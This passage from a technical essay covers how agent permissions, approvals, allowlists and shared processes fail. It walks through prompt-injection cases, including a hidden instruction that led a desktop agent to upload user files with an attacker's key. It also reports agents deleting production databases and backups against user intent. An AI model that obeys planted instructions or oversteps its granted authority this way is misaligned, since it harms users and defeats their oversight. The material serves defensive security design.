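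According to Roy, a control that enforced the intended rule would have to check each file as a program opens it and know which program will use the contents. It would also have to prevent a program with permission to read the file from automatically passing that permission to programs it starts, and prevent the agent from gaining the permission merely by starting the compiler. Even then, the compiler's output might contain the protected text. ActPlane, a research system that Roy examines, can base a decision on a process's ancestry, but its restrictions pass from the agent to the compiler and so break the build. An exception for the compiler would let the agent start the compiler and read what it prints.

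A broker can approximate the rule. The protected files would belong to a separate user account, which would run a fixed build procedure that the agent can't edit. The agent could only request a build of a particular version of its code and would receive a filtered reply. But a compiler's error message often quotes the faulty line, which may come from a protected file. If the broker removes that line, the agent loses information it needs to correct its work. Roy recommends this arrangement when the protected files change rarely and are separate from the code under development. In the current deployment, Roy accepts the leak through error messages and has not closed the compiler route.

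### What an approved domain covers

A network allowlist commonly works through a proxy, a program that relays connections and refuses those to unlisted domains. According to Anthropic's documentation, the proxy in Claude Code's sandbox restricts which domains the agent can reach but does not otherwise inspect the traffic. Docker, whose software runs agents in isolated machines, warns of a similar limit in its own proxy. If a user allows a broad domain such as GitHub's, the agent can reach anything anyone has put there, and it may be able to send data out the same way.

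Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* describes such a leak in Claude Cowork, a desktop agent for general office work. Cowork runs code in a virtual machine that can access a folder the user selects, and a proxy limits its network connections to an allowlist of domains. The list had to include the domain of Anthropic's API because Cowork depends on it, but the API also lets customers upload files to their accounts.

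An outside party reported a case in which a file in the user's folder contained hidden instructions and an access key for an attacker's Anthropic account. Claude followed the instructions, read other files in the folder and uploaded them with the attacker's key. The proxy allowed the upload because the destination was on the company's allowlist, so the data left without any breach of the virtual machine's boundary.

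Anthropic's engineers fixed this with a proxy inside the virtual machine that inspects requests to Anthropic's API. It allows only requests that carry the session token issued to that machine, so a request with an attacker's key fails. It also blocks certain request headers that could make Anthropic's servers fetch material on the sender's behalf. The check has to run on the user's side because Anthropic's servers can't tell a Cowork request from any other customer's.

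Anthropic concluded that an entry on a destination list is better understood as a "capability grant" than as a filter. Whoever adds a domain permits every function the agent can reach through it, including ones they did not consider. The operations agent would have the same weakness if its list contained only the mail provider's domain. An attacker with an account at that provider could supply a key, and the agent would then send mail from the attacker's account rather than the company's.

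The new proxy restricts whose account the agent can use, which was enough to prevent this leak. It would be less effective on a service where the agent's own account can publish material publicly. There, the company would also have to restrict what the agent can do with that account, for instance by letting it download code but not create a public page.

*Caging the Agents* (2026), a study of agents in healthcare, describes a deployment in which each group of agents has its own list of allowed domains. Research agents can reach GitHub, a project tracker and the model's provider, while operations agents can reach the provider and two messaging services. According to the paper, these lists prevent an agent from contacting arbitrary mail servers whatever instructions it receives. The lists greatly reduce the number of places data can go, but GitHub and the messaging services host many people's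 accounts, and a list of domains alone cannot allow the company's account while blocking an attacker's.

The lists also need maintenance. The deployment enforces them on network addresses, and large services change the addresses behind their domain names. Developers sometimes need temporary access to a new service, and each exception allows access to every function of that service unless another control limits it.

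### Checking the account and the recipient

Pirch and colleagues recommend filters that limit which functions an add-on may call, which accounts it may contact in a messaging application, and which domains it may reach. They want the same limits to apply to web browsing, email, shell commands and add-ons. Even basic network filtering was uncommon in the agents they examined.

*Environment Steering* (2026) goes further and recommends checking the recipient, payment account or owner of the remote resource rather than the content. Scanning a message for private data can block legitimate mail that contains the same value. If the user's request names the recipient, the executor can check the outgoing message's recipient against that name, so planted text cannot redirect the message. When a user asks the agent to pay a bill, however, the account number may appear only on the bill. The policy must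 then require that the number come from that bill and not from other text the agent has read.

*Environment Steering* says that an allowlist of destinations is enough to stop data theft when the trusted task names the destination. That is true only if the named recipient is entitled to everything the agent might send, which is not the case when the recipient is an attacker who opened a ticket as a customer.

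## Approving a capability

A company can put deployment on an operations agent's allowlist, but it can't write a rule in advance for whether a particular release should go out tonight. Many systems therefore require approval when the agent makes the request. The designer has to decide what the approval covers, how long it lasts, who may give it, and what happens if nobody answers.

### Scope and duration

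The narrowest approval covers one exact request, such as deploying build 812 to the production servers. A wider one covers a kind of action, such as any deployment to the test servers, and the widest covers the deployment tool with every target and option. Wider approvals mean fewer prompts, but they allow requests that the approver has never seen.

Suppose an engineer approves an agent's deployment of build 812. Later, the agent reads a ticket with a planted instruction to deploy build 790, an old version with a known security flaw. If the engineer gave permission for one use, the executor has to request her approval again, and she may notice the old build number. If she approved the whole deployment tool for the rest of the session, and the session is still open, build 790 goes to production without a prompt. A permanent grant for the tool has the same effect even if the ticket arrives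 months later, unless somebody has revoked it. Scope matters as much as duration. Even a permanent grant would have kept build 790 out of production if it had covered only the test servers.

Coding agents let users choose how long an approval lasts. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, reports that Copilot CLI and Codex distinguish one-off approvals from permission for a session or longer. OpenClaw's documentation on running commands, *Exec approvals*, lists three answers: allow once, allow always and deny. Choosing "allow always" creates an allowlist entry, with the usual weaknesses. In the documentation's sample settings, someone has permanently approved a search for the word "TODO", and the resulting entry lets the agent run that search program with any arguments.

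NVIDIA's *Practical Security Guidance for Sandboxing Agentic Workflows and Managing Execution Risk* rejects reusing one approval for later actions that would otherwise break the sandbox's rules. It says that "allow-once / run-many is not an adequate control" and that the software should never store such approvals. For example, a developer may have a good reason to let the agent edit the file that her shell runs at startup. If the approval persists, a planted instruction can later make the agent add malicious code to that file without prompting her. NVIDIA does accept some standing permissions, such as an allowlist entry for reading one particular key. It objects to turning a single approval into a standing rule that nobody evaluated as one. It also says that some actions should be blocked even if the user would approve them, including any change the agent might make to its own configuration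 files.

Asking for approval every time produces more prompts, and NVIDIA itself warns that people stop reading them. Its scheme relies on the sandbox to keep prompts rare, and Anthropic saw prompts fall by 84% after adding one to Claude Code. Parkinson, Wang and Mustafa (2026), in *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning*, propose a compromise in which an agent gets extra authority for a fixed period, within limits set by its owner. Each repeated request uses up more of the agent's limited budget. They have not yet tested the idea.

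### Who may answer

An approval must also come from someone authorized to give it. OpenClaw can post approval requests in group chats. In a Telegram group, for instance, everyone may see a request, but only people on OpenClaw's list of approvers can accept or refuse it.

An approval request expires by default if nobody answers within 30 minutes, and OpenClaw treats it as denied, according to OpenClaw's *Exec approvals advanced*. OpenClaw also refuses the command by default when it can't reach anyone to ask, although an administrator can change that setting to let the command run. UT Austin's lecture *Authorization you build* warns programmers never to treat an operator's absence as permission. It adds that a scheduled job has no approval prompt unless its developer builds one, because the coding agent's own prompts don't cover a program that calls outside services directly.

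Refusing approval also has a downside, since an urgent security fix may have to wait until morning. The lecture allows for an emergency route with a stronger identity check, fuller logging and a review afterwards.

### Binding the approval to the request

Approving an exact request offers little protection if the request can change before deployment. The agent might substitute another build, or somebody might replace the package on disk. To prevent this, the executor binds the approval to the request.

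The executor starts by writing the request in a standard form, with the same fields in the same order every time, so that identical requests produce identical text. It shows the engineer those fields rather than the agent's description of them. If she agrees, it computes a digest, a short fingerprint that changes if any part of the text changes, and stores it with her name, an expiry time and a number that works only once. For build 812, the record and the later check might look like this:

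```
request  = standard_form(action = "deploy", package = digest(build_812),
                         target = "production", replaces = "build 805")
approval = (digest(request), engineer, expires in 15 minutes, single-use number)

just before deploying:
    rebuild the request from the current package, target and live version
    refuse if its digest differs from the one in the approval
    refuse if the approval has expired or its number is already used
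```

The request has to identify the package by its contents. If the engineer approves "the latest build", somebody can later make that name refer to a different build without changing the text or the digest. The request also includes the live version because her decision depended on it. If a colleague has deployed build 806 in the meantime, the executor must prepare a new request and ask again.

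*Approve What, Exactly?* (2026) simulated four attacks that happen after approval: changing the arguments, reusing an old approval, stretching a grant to a new recipient, and swapping the target of a file link. All four succeeded every time against approvals without binding, and none succeeded against the paper's own design, which binds the approval to the effect. Asking the approver for a one-time code didn't stop the changed arguments or the swapped link, because the code isn't tied to the call it unlocks. The approver was simulated, and the paper acknowledges that the results follow from how the designs work.

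Ma and Schmid (2026), in *SecureClaw*, build a complete system around this check. They treat the software that runs the model as untrusted. It can propose an action, but a trusted gateway adds the user's identity and the session, puts the request in standard form and computes

h = HMAC-SHA256(k, Canon(ρ)),

where ρ is the request, Canon(ρ) is its standard form and k is a secret key. HMAC is a digest that nobody can produce without the key, and only the trusted components hold it.

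In Ma and Schmid's example, an agent has to send an invoice to a colleague for approval. The gateway keeps the invoice and gives the agent a reference number with a short summary, such as the vendor, the amount and the due date. In the preview step, the agent proposes to send the referenced invoice, and a policy engine ties its decision to the digest of that exact request. In the commit step, a separate executor recomputes the digest and checks that the approval is recent and unused. It also checks any confirmation the policy required from the user. If all the checks pass, it fetches the invoice and sends it. If the agent has changed the recipient since the preview, the digests differ and the executor refuses. The agent can't bypass the executor because only the executor can reach the email service.

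Ma and Schmid attacked the commit step with 25 forged, altered or reused approvals, and the executor rejected them all while accepting four legitimate ones. On AgentDojo with GPT-4o-mini, 4 of 629 attacks (0.6%) succeeded, compared with 31% without a defence, but the share of harmless tasks completed fell from 70% to 61%. The policy had allowed the harmful action in all four cases. In three, the attacker had chosen who the action was for, and in the fourth the agent changed the wrong object. Binding ensures that the executor performs what the policy approved, so it can't correct a policy that approves the wrong thing.

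OpenClaw applies a similar check to shell commands. It binds each approval to the working directory, the exact arguments, any environment variables set for the command and, where possible, the program's location. If the command runs a script, OpenClaw also tries to bind the script file, and refuses to run it if the file has changed since the approval. If it can't identify exactly one file to bind, it refuses the command even if a person would approve it. The documentation describes file binding as best-effort, because a script may load other files that OpenClaw doesn't track.

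OpenClaw's approvals mainly prevent accidents. They are "not a per-user auth boundary", according to the documentation. OpenClaw treats everyone who can log in to its gateway, the program that receives requests and passes them on, as a trusted operator of the whole installation. Two employees who share a gateway therefore can't rely on approvals to protect them from each other. An approved command can change any file that the machine or sandbox allows it to change.

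### How carefully people read prompts

Anthropic found that Claude Code users approved about 93% of permission prompts, and its *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) gives a more recent figure of 97%. A high rate does not by itself show that the approvals were wrong. If one prompt in a thousand is dangerous, a perfect reviewer approves 99.9% of prompts, and someone who approves everything without reading it approves 100%. Anthropic points out that the same users reject 39% of the plans Claude proposes. But people may reject a plan because they want a different design, so the comparison is weak evidence of their attention to danger.

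New users approve actions automatically in around 20% of their sessions, and experienced users do so about twice as often, according to The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else*. Anthropic's data also show experienced users interrupting the agent more often, although The Decoder calls the increase small. They may have stopped checking individual steps and started watching the work as a whole, which helps only if they notice when it goes wrong. *Let the Agent Do It?* cautions that repeated approval may reflect habit, fatigue or the need to keep moving rather than growing trust. Several approvals could therefore be a poor reason for a product to offer a permanent grant.

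Researchers have to plant dangerous requests to measure users' attention to approval prompts. Anthropic hired 1,053 testers for a coding study and, partway through each session, replaced the text of one prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of testers refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. The testers weren't working on their own projects, so they had less to lose than real users. Anthropic also ran the study in support of a product that replaces these prompts.

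Reviewers were more careful in two smaller studies. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, had 113 people without software backgrounds supervise an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions, 7 of which went beyond what the user had asked for. Participants who reviewed each action separately approved about 40% of those seven. Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026), in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, found that reviewers with a conventional prompt approved 55% of unsafe requests. Half of all requests in that study were unsafe, which probably kept reviewers more alert than in Anthropic's study, where each session had one unsafe request. Anthropic's setup is closer in this respect to ordinary work, where dangerous requests are rare.

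What the prompt shows also makes a difference. In an example from Hossain and colleagues, a user tells an agent to send an auditor summary totals only. A planted note leads the agent to copy the raw invoice rows into a file, and the agent then asks to send that file to the auditor. The recipient and the tool are both acceptable, so a reviewer who sees only this request has no reason to refuse. Hossain and colleagues tested four versions of the prompt on 80 unpaid volunteers, 20 for each version:

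| What the reviewer saw | Unsafe requests approved | Harmless requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 s |
| Exact arguments | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 s |
| Arguments, the user's restriction and a log of earlier steps | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 s |
| The same facts, with a sentence on the combined effect | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 s |

Most of the improvement came from the added facts. The benefit of the sentence describing the combined effect is less certain, because the adjusted difference was a 7.9-point reduction with a 95% interval from a 19.7-point reduction to a 3.8-point increase. The sentence also has to be correct, and in a separate test, the monitor that supplies it detected 89.2% of 120 violations. A reviewer would get no warning of the rest.

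Most approval prompts for shell commands show the command but not its effect. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents mishandling files and found that user review had contributed to 105 of them. In 80, the user had turned on automatic approval. In 31, the prompt was uninformative. For example, a request to run a setup script didn't indicate what the script contained. These are reports of failures, so they don't show how often approval works.

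Showing users fewer prompts doesn't necessarily improve their decisions. Some of Yan's participants set standing rules for four kinds of consequence, such as spending money or deleting something, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for each. This cut the prompts from 18 to about 11, but these participants blocked 20 percentage points less overreach than those who were asked to approve every action. They had chosen "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, which left those decisions until the agent made a request. Of the 148 overreaching actions that went through, they had approved 133 individually. Yan compared whole designs that differed in several ways, so the study can't show why these participants approved more.

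### Automated approval

Anthropic's auto mode replaces most prompts with a classifier, a model that decides whether each action is safe and within the scope of the user's request. Auto mode became the default for new Claude Code sessions on individual and team plans in August 2026. By November it was the starting mode for interactive sessions on every plan, according to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026).

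The classifier reads the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. Anthropic withholds the results of those calls, which may contain planted text, and the agent's explanations, which could sway the classifier. A fast first stage flags anything doubtful, and a slower second stage reasons about the flagged actions. If the classifier blocks an action, the agent looks for a safer way to continue. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, Claude Code prompts a person to decide, or stops if nobody is available.

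Anthropic reports that the classifier in auto mode misses about 17% of overeager actions, which serve the user's goal but go beyond what the user authorized. The figure comes from 52 real actions that employees had refused or that Anthropic had flagged afterwards, so a standard 95% interval runs from about 9% to 29%. The classifier also refused 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary tool calls. The first stage alone would have missed only 6.6% of the overeager actions but refused 8.5% of the ordinary calls, so Anthropic accepted more misses in return for fewer interruptions.

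In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier recognized the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had consented. For example, a user who asked the agent to "clean up the PR" (a proposed set of code changes) had not agreed to let it overwrite the project's history. This is the same scope problem, because the classifier extended an approval to an action the user never considered.

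Auto mode blocked 89% of the dangerous commands from the study with paid testers, many more than the testers did. Anthropic also compared real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly asked for appeared in 6.3% of the manually approved sessions and 2.4% of those in auto mode. But users had chosen their own mode and may have used the two modes for different work. In an outside test of prompt injection, none of 720 attacks succeeded against three Claude models in auto mode. That result is weak evidence of how well the classifier works, because only 0.09% of attacks succeeded against the company's latest models with permission checks switched off.

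### Actions that nobody can undo

Anthropic still advises people to review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves. The UT Austin lecture sorts actions by how far their effects reach and how easily they can be reversed. In its scheme, an agent may read files or edit a private copy without asking. A person must approve the exact request before the agent sends an email or deploys software, and deleting data requires two people or the emergency route. Ma and Schmid likewise recommend cautious confirmation rules for irreversible actions. If a classifier wrongly allows an edit to a private copy, somebody can restore the old version, but nobody can restore a deleted database that has no backup. A person may also know something that isn't in the classifier's input, such as a decision made by phone to postpone the release.

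In Anthropic's experiment, adding a routine approval prompt to the classifier would have blocked almost no extra commands. The testers refused only six that the classifier would have allowed, so requiring approval from both would have raised the number blocked from 937 to 943 out of 1,053. An engineer might do much better if she were responsible for the servers, reviewed only a few deployments a week and could see the package, the target and the likely effects. None of these studies tested that arrangement, though Hossain and colleagues' results suggest that the extra information would help.

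### What approval cannot repair

Code can run before the user has agreed to anything. Anthropic received three reports of this between mid-2025 and January 2026. In the simplest case, Claude Code read a project's settings at startup, before it asked whether the user trusted the folder, and those settings could contain a command to run. Claude Code now reads them only after the user has answered.

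A company can inspect a tool on its own machine and pin its version, but the operator of a hosted tool can also change its behaviour at any time after approval. Suppose the operations agent uses a hosted translation service for tickets in other languages. If the operator later starts to keep copies of the tickets, the agent's requests look the same and their digests still match. Anthropic recommends trying an unreviewed tool on fake data first, but this test can't reveal changes the operator makes later.

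Approving an action also doesn't reduce the authority of the credential behind it. Parkinson and colleagues describe a coding assistant connected to GitHub with a broad access token. To summarize the open issues in one repository, the assistant needs two read-only tools. The token gives it about 40 tools, including 16 that can make changes, and covers every repository the user can access. A permission prompt for reading the issues doesn't show the user this additional access. In a reported attack on such a setup, an instruction planted in a public repository led an agent to read its user's private repositories and publish what it found. A token that could only read the public repository would have prevented this.

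The UT Austin lecture describes a similar weakness in a case from July 2025, when an agent on the programming platform Replit erased a live database. The user had repeatedly told it to make no changes, but the same credential gave access to both the development and the live systems. A person who saw the exact command beforehand might have refused it. If the agent's credential had covered only the development system, the command couldn't have reached the live data even if someone had approved it.

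The company's deployment key has the same fault. After the engineer approves build 812, the handler uses a key that can deploy any build to any server. NVIDIA recommends a broker that issues short-lived credentials for the current task. A broker could give the handler a token that can deploy only build 812 and expires within minutes, if the production servers can enforce such a narrow limit.

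## What actions share inside one service

A short-lived token for build 812 limits what a bad deployment request can do. But in the simplest version of the operations agent, the deployment handler shares a process with the ticket, database and email handlers, so a fault in any handler can reach what the other three use.

### What the handlers have in common

The handlers share the process's memory. Suppose a bug in the ticket handler lets a malformed attachment from a customer run an attacker's code. That code can read the deployment key, which is in the same memory. In languages such as Python and JavaScript, it can usually also replace functions that belong to other handlers while the program runs. One handler can also stop all four by accident, if it crashes the process or uses up its memory. According to the plugin documentation of openskynet, a fork of OpenClaw, a bug in one plugin can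 crash the whole gateway.

Environment variables also belong to the whole process, and developers often use them to pass credentials to a program. Every handler can read them, and any program that a handler starts normally inherits a copy. A handler that starts a log-search utility may therefore give it the database password. In one scenario in *Security Risks in Tool-Enabled AI Agents* (Goel, 2026), a small agent built on GPT-5.1 accessed secrets in environment variables in all ten runs. Goel designed the scenario to show the problem, so the result doesn't estimate how often this happens in ordinary use, but the access required no software flaw. Environment variables also hold settings. If the email handler changes the process's time zone to suit one customer, the database handler may get another customer's contract date wrong by a day.

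Moving the credentials to a vault helps only if the vault authenticates each handler separately. If it authenticates only the process, any handler can get any key.

Open connections cause a similar problem. A service typically logs in to its database once and keeps several connections open for its handlers to borrow. An attacker's code in the ticket handler can send queries over one of these connections without learning the password. Ordinary bugs can also leak data through shared connections. A connection may carry a setting that restricts queries to one customer's records. If an action fails before resetting it, the next handler to borrow the connection may read the wrong customer's data.

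Handlers often write temporary files to the same folder. If the ticket handler saves every attachment under the same name and the email handler later sends the file with that name, one customer's contract can go to another customer when two tasks run at once. Running the handlers as separate processes doesn't prevent this if they share a user account, because they all have that account's file permissions. Grida's *Execution authority*, a design document for software that hosts agents, warns that removing a credential from a program's environment doesn't protect the file it came from, which other programs under the same account may still be able to read.

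Logs carry information from one action to a later one. *Understanding and Evaluating Claw-like Agent Security Through a Computer-Systems Lens* (Niu, Qu and colleagues, 2026) describes how OpenClaw's gateway records every tool call, with its full arguments, in a file that the agent can read. If one call contains a password, a later, harmless request to look through the recent log exposes the password to the model, which may repeat it. A failed action can have the same effect, as in one of Goel's examples, where a build tool writes API keys into its error log.

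The model's conversation is shared as well. One customer's record is still in the context when the agent answers the next customer, and a line planted in a ticket can influence a deployment request an hour later. Giving each handler its own process separates memory and open connections but not the conversation, because every result still goes back to the same model. Separate conversations don't always help either. According to OpenClaw's *Security trust model*, any agent that has tools and runs outside a sandbox can by default read and search the sessions of every other agent on the same gateway, including other users' transcripts, though an administrator can narrow this access.

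### The union of authority

Let A_i be the authority that handler i needs, expressed as a set of operations on resources. Let A_0 be the authority the executor needs for its own work, such as reading the policy and writing the log. A process that runs n handlers then holds at least

U = A_0 ∪ A_1 ∪ … ∪ A_n.

The allowlist defines the set L of requests that the executor accepts. As long as every handler keeps to its contract, an attacker who controls the model can cause only what the requests in L permit, which may be much less than U. For the operations agent, L permits email to a ticket's contacts, while U includes email to anyone.

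Suppose the attacker's code is running inside handler j. It does not need to submit a request, so the executor's check never applies to it. It can use the keys directly, call another handler's functions, or overwrite the check. It therefore has all of U, whichever handler it started from. The attacker gains U \ A_j, which is everything in U outside the handler's own authority, A_j. For the ticket handler, this includes the customer database, the company's email and its production servers.

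L appears in neither expression. A stricter allowlist may make it harder to get malicious input to a vulnerable handler, but it doesn't limit what the attacker's code can do once it runs. U is also a worst case, since many bugs give an attacker less than the ability to run code. For example, a flaw that only lets an attacker change one database query exposes only what that query can reach.

Sharing also makes it more likely that somebody steals the most valuable key. Let p_i be the chance that an attacker takes over handler i in a given year, and suppose these events are independent. The chance that the attacker gets the deployment key is

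1 − (1 − p_1)(1 − p_2) … (1 − p_n).

If four handlers share a service and each has an independent 1% chance of compromise, the chance that the key is exposed is about 3.9%, compared with 1% if only the deployment handler could reach it. If the company then adds a translation handler from an unknown publisher, with a 10% chance of compromise, the chance rises to about 13.5%. These probabilities are invented, but they show how the least trustworthy handler can determine most of the risk to a key it never uses. Real failures are not fully independent, since handlers that use the same flawed library may all be vulnerable at once.

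Some executors attach a list of permissions to each handler and check it in code. This restricts a handler that works as intended, but code that has taken over the process can ignore the list. Grida's document describes a process's effective authority as the union of the authority its parts hold, and adds that "logical labels inside one process are not isolation".

### OpenClaw's gateway

OpenClaw is a well-documented example of a shared service. According to OpenClaw's *The trust boundary*, its long-running gateway owns the connections to chat applications, the configuration and the credentials. The gateway can send commands to a sandbox, but by default sandboxing is off and commands run on the gateway's own machine without approval prompts.

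Users can extend OpenClaw with skills, which are mainly written instructions for the model, and with native plugins, which are code. OpenClaw's *Plugin internals* explains that the gateway loads native plugins into its own process, where they add their functions to a central registry. The registry catches mistakes, such as two plugins that claim the same model provider, but doesn't limit what a plugin's code can reach. OpenClaw also has detailed rules about which plugin owns which files and callbacks, but the documentation states that these rules "do not make native plugins a sandbox". A March 2026 GitLab advisory, *OpenClaw plugin runtime command execution is part of trusted plugin boundary*, likewise says that OpenClaw treats plugins as trusted code.

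Niu and colleagues measured the consequences with 406 attack tasks on OpenClaw and two related platforms, NemoClaw and SeClaw. They ran each task in a fresh container with five models. They planted marked, fake credentials in the agent's files and, for attacks meant to steal them, searched the agent's messages, logs and other outputs for the markers. On OpenClaw, 69.7% of all attacks succeeded with GPT-5.4, compared with 21.9% with Claude Opus 4.6.

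It made no difference to attacks that used a malicious plugin. These succeeded every time on OpenClaw and NemoClaw, because the plugin's code ran inside the gateway without needing any decision from the model. NemoClaw runs its gateway and its tool executor under separate user accounts, but this didn't stop the attack because the gateway itself loaded the plugin. The attacks never succeeded on SeClaw because it doesn't load plugins bundled with skills, which also means its users can't have those extensions.

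Each of these tests began with the plugin already installed, so the 100% figure describes what a malicious plugin can do once the gateway has loaded it, not how often users would install one. Malicious extensions are still common enough to be a practical concern. Niu and colleagues cite a count of more than 1,184 malicious skills in OpenClaw's official marketplace, and a skill can include a plugin. The tests used OpenClaw and NemoClaw releases from March 2026, and later versions may behave differently.

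OpenClaw tells people who distrust each other to run separate gateways, ideally under separate accounts or on separate machines. A native plugin isn't separated in this way from the gateway that loads it, so a user who installs one trusts its author with everything the gateway holds, even if the plugin only adds a voice for reading messages aloud.

### Borrowed authority

Some failures don't require compromised code. Norm Hardy described one in 1988, in *The Confused Deputy*. A compiler on a commercial time-sharing system had permission to write to a system folder, where it kept usage statistics. The same folder contained the company's billing records. Users could name a file to receive the compiler's debugging output, and one user named the billing file. The user had no permission to change that file, but the compiler did, so the operating system let the compiler overwrite the billing records.

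The compiler was acting for both the company that ran the system, which gave it its folder permission, and a user, who gave it the file name. Nothing made it specify whose permission it was relying on when it wrote the file. Permission that a program exercises automatically because of the account or process it runs in is called ambient authority. Hardy proposed using capabilities, so that the user would give the compiler permission to write to a particular file instead of only the file's name. Users can't give a permission they don't have.

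An agent's shared service can easily become a confused deputy, because it uses the company's credentials for requests from many people. Suppose an employee may see only the customers in her own region, but the agent's database account can read them all. If she asks about a customer elsewhere and the executor doesn't check her rights, the handler returns the record. Goel describes an assistant whose users can obtain source code they couldn't open themselves. Anyone who steals one employee's account can then use the agent's access too. OpenClaw warns that everybody who can message an agent with tools shares that agent's authority, which is a reason to be careful about adding such an agent to a group chat.

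Running the database handler in its own process wouldn't prevent this, because the handler needs the authority it misuses. The executor has to check the rights of the person who made the request, as Sohail and Haider's action contracts do. Goel also recommends "on-behalf-of" tokens, which let the agent act for a user without exceeding that user's own rights. The outside service can then refuse a request that the executor should have stopped. These tokens help less against prompt injection, since planted text can still lead the agent to misuse rights the user has.

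Ambient authority can also cause damage when nobody is trying to deceive the agent. PocketOS makes software that car-rental companies use for reservations, payments and vehicle tracking. Its founder, Crane, reported in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing* that the coding agent Cursor, running Claude Opus 4.6, deleted the company's production database and the backups on the same storage volume. Hackread's *Cursor AI Agent Wipes PocketOS Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* dates the deletion to 24 April 2026.

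The agent was doing a routine task in a staging environment, a copy of the system for testing, when a credential didn't match. According to Cyber Security News' *AI Coding Agent Powered by Claude Opus 4.6 Deletes Production Database* (2026), it tried to fix this by deleting a storage volume at Railway, PocketOS's hosting provider. It searched the code for a token and found one in an unrelated file. PocketOS had created that token to manage domain names, but Railway also accepted it for deleting volumes. The Verge's *PocketOS maker says an AI agent “deleted our production database in 9 seconds”* reports that the company hadn't realized the token allowed this, and that it eventually recovered the data. The Verge also advises caution about the details because some come from the chatbot's own explanation.

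If the account is right, the agent could use every credential in every file it could read, whatever the credential was for. Keeping the token out of the agent's reach, or restricting it to domain names, would have prevented the deletion. Backups in a separate location, under a different credential, would have made it much less serious. An instruction to leave production alone would have been weaker protection. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (Jarmak, 2026) argues that blast radius depends on what an agent can effectively do, and that a warning in the prompt removes none of those abilities.

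### What one action leaves for the next

A permitted action can change what a later, approved action does. Suppose the operations agent may edit a shared settings file without approval, because the file mostly contains harmless preferences. The file also contains the address of the test servers, and a planted instruction leads the agent to replace it with that of the production servers. An engineer later approves deploying an experimental build to "test". The text of the request doesn't change after she approves it, so its digest still matches, and the handler looks up the address and installs the build in production.

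Docker describes a flaw of this kind in Cursor, CVE-2026-22708, in which a command that ran without approval could change settings that altered what a later, approved command did.

Changes to an agent's stored memory or configuration can last much longer than one task. OpenClaw previously used a denylist to stop the model from changing protected gateway settings. According to an advisory in OSV, a public database of software vulnerabilities, version 2026.4.23 replaced the denylist with an allowlist of a few settings for the model, its prompts and when it responds to mentions. The gateway now refuses any other configuration change an agent attempts.

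Niu and colleagues also tested attacks on memory and configuration, including whether a planted instruction survived a restart and affected the next conversation. On OpenClaw, these attacks succeeded 10% of the time with Claude Opus 4.6 and 78.3% with GPT-5.1-Codex. A more careful model helps against these attacks, although it made no difference against malicious plugins. *Security, Privacy, and Ethical Risks in OpenClaw* (Jin, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) notes that stored content can also influence the agent's later behavior in other channels and towards other users.

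The executor can reduce this risk by looking up the server's address before it asks for approval, showing it to the engineer and including it in the digest. It can also start each approved command with a fixed set of environment variables instead of whatever earlier actions left behind. It can't discard all state from earlier actions, though, because an agent needs some of those results to finish its work. The developer has to decide which state can change the effect of a sensitive action, and will probably miss some of it.

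### One caller

The operations agent uses the same key for every email, so the mail provider's records look the same whether an employee asked for the message, a line planted in a ticket prompted it, or a compromised library sent it. Niu and colleagues describe the same weakness in OpenClaw, which uses one set of credentials for outbound calls, whatever prompted them. An outside service can therefore identify the caller only as "the agent".

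When the handlers share one database account, a leak is harder to investigate. If customer records appear on a public website, the database's log may show that the agent's account read them, but not which handler's code did so. The executor's own log can connect each request to a user and a task. This is enough to trace a model error or a planted instruction, because both pass through the executor. But an attacker's code running inside the process can bypass the log or write false entries in it. Copying entries to another machine as they are written would protect those made before the attacker took over, but later entries could still be false.

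The response is also more disruptive, because if the company's engineers suspect the mail library, they have to replace all four credentials, any of which the library's code could have copied. Unusual behavior is harder to notice too. An attempt to read ten thousand customer records may look like an ordinary report under the shared account, but it would stand out if the email handler had its own database account with access only to the ticket's contacts.

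Grida's document allows shared enforcement mechanisms only if they preserve the identity and authority of whoever is behind each connection and file operation. An executor can do part of this by attaching a user's name and a task number to every outgoing request. The outside service has to trust the executor to attach the correct ones, whereas it can verify a separate credential itself.

### When sharing is reasonable

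Separating handlers gains little if they all need the same authority. If A_1 = A_2 = … = A_n, then U \ A_j contains nothing except the executor's own authority. An agent with a calculator, a unit converter and a tool that looks up public exchange rates is close to this case. It stores no secrets, so an attacker who took over the converter would get some computing time and perhaps a network connection. The connection could still be a problem if the machine can reach the company's internal network.

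The handlers' origin also matters, because the union is dangerous only if something goes wrong in one of them. Four short handlers written by the company's own engineers, with few outside libraries, are less risky than one plugin from a public marketplace. But trusting a handler's developers isn't enough if it processes material from strangers, because honest developers may still have left a bug, for example in the ticket handler's code for opening attachments.

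Grida's design doesn't require a separate process for every tool. Whether a tool needs one depends on who chooses the inputs that carry authority and how completely the operation limits its own effects. A function that contacts one fixed provider can stay in the main process. A function that lets the model supply any web address is treated as raw execution and confined, unless the main program checks each address and redirect against an existing grant. The design does require separation for parties that hold many credentials or don't trust each other, when merging their authority would break the limits set for either of them.

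A personal assistant with one user is a less clear case. OpenClaw's defaults assume a single trusted operator who already has access to the accounts and files the agent uses. OpenClaw also explicitly supports small teams whose members trust each other and share this access. Separate gateways would do little to protect team members from each other. This is a weaker argument for keeping plugins in the same process, because the plugins' authors are not on the team.

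A shared service is also simpler. The operations agent's daily email limit is easy to enforce when one process keeps the count. If several processes can send mail, they need a common counter that stays correct when two of them use it at once. A single executor gives developers one place to change a policy. OpenClaw, for example, has one tool for sending messages through every chat application. Plugins send the messages, but they can't add new kinds of message action while the gateway is running. A developer who wants to restrict messages can therefore start from one fixed list of actions.

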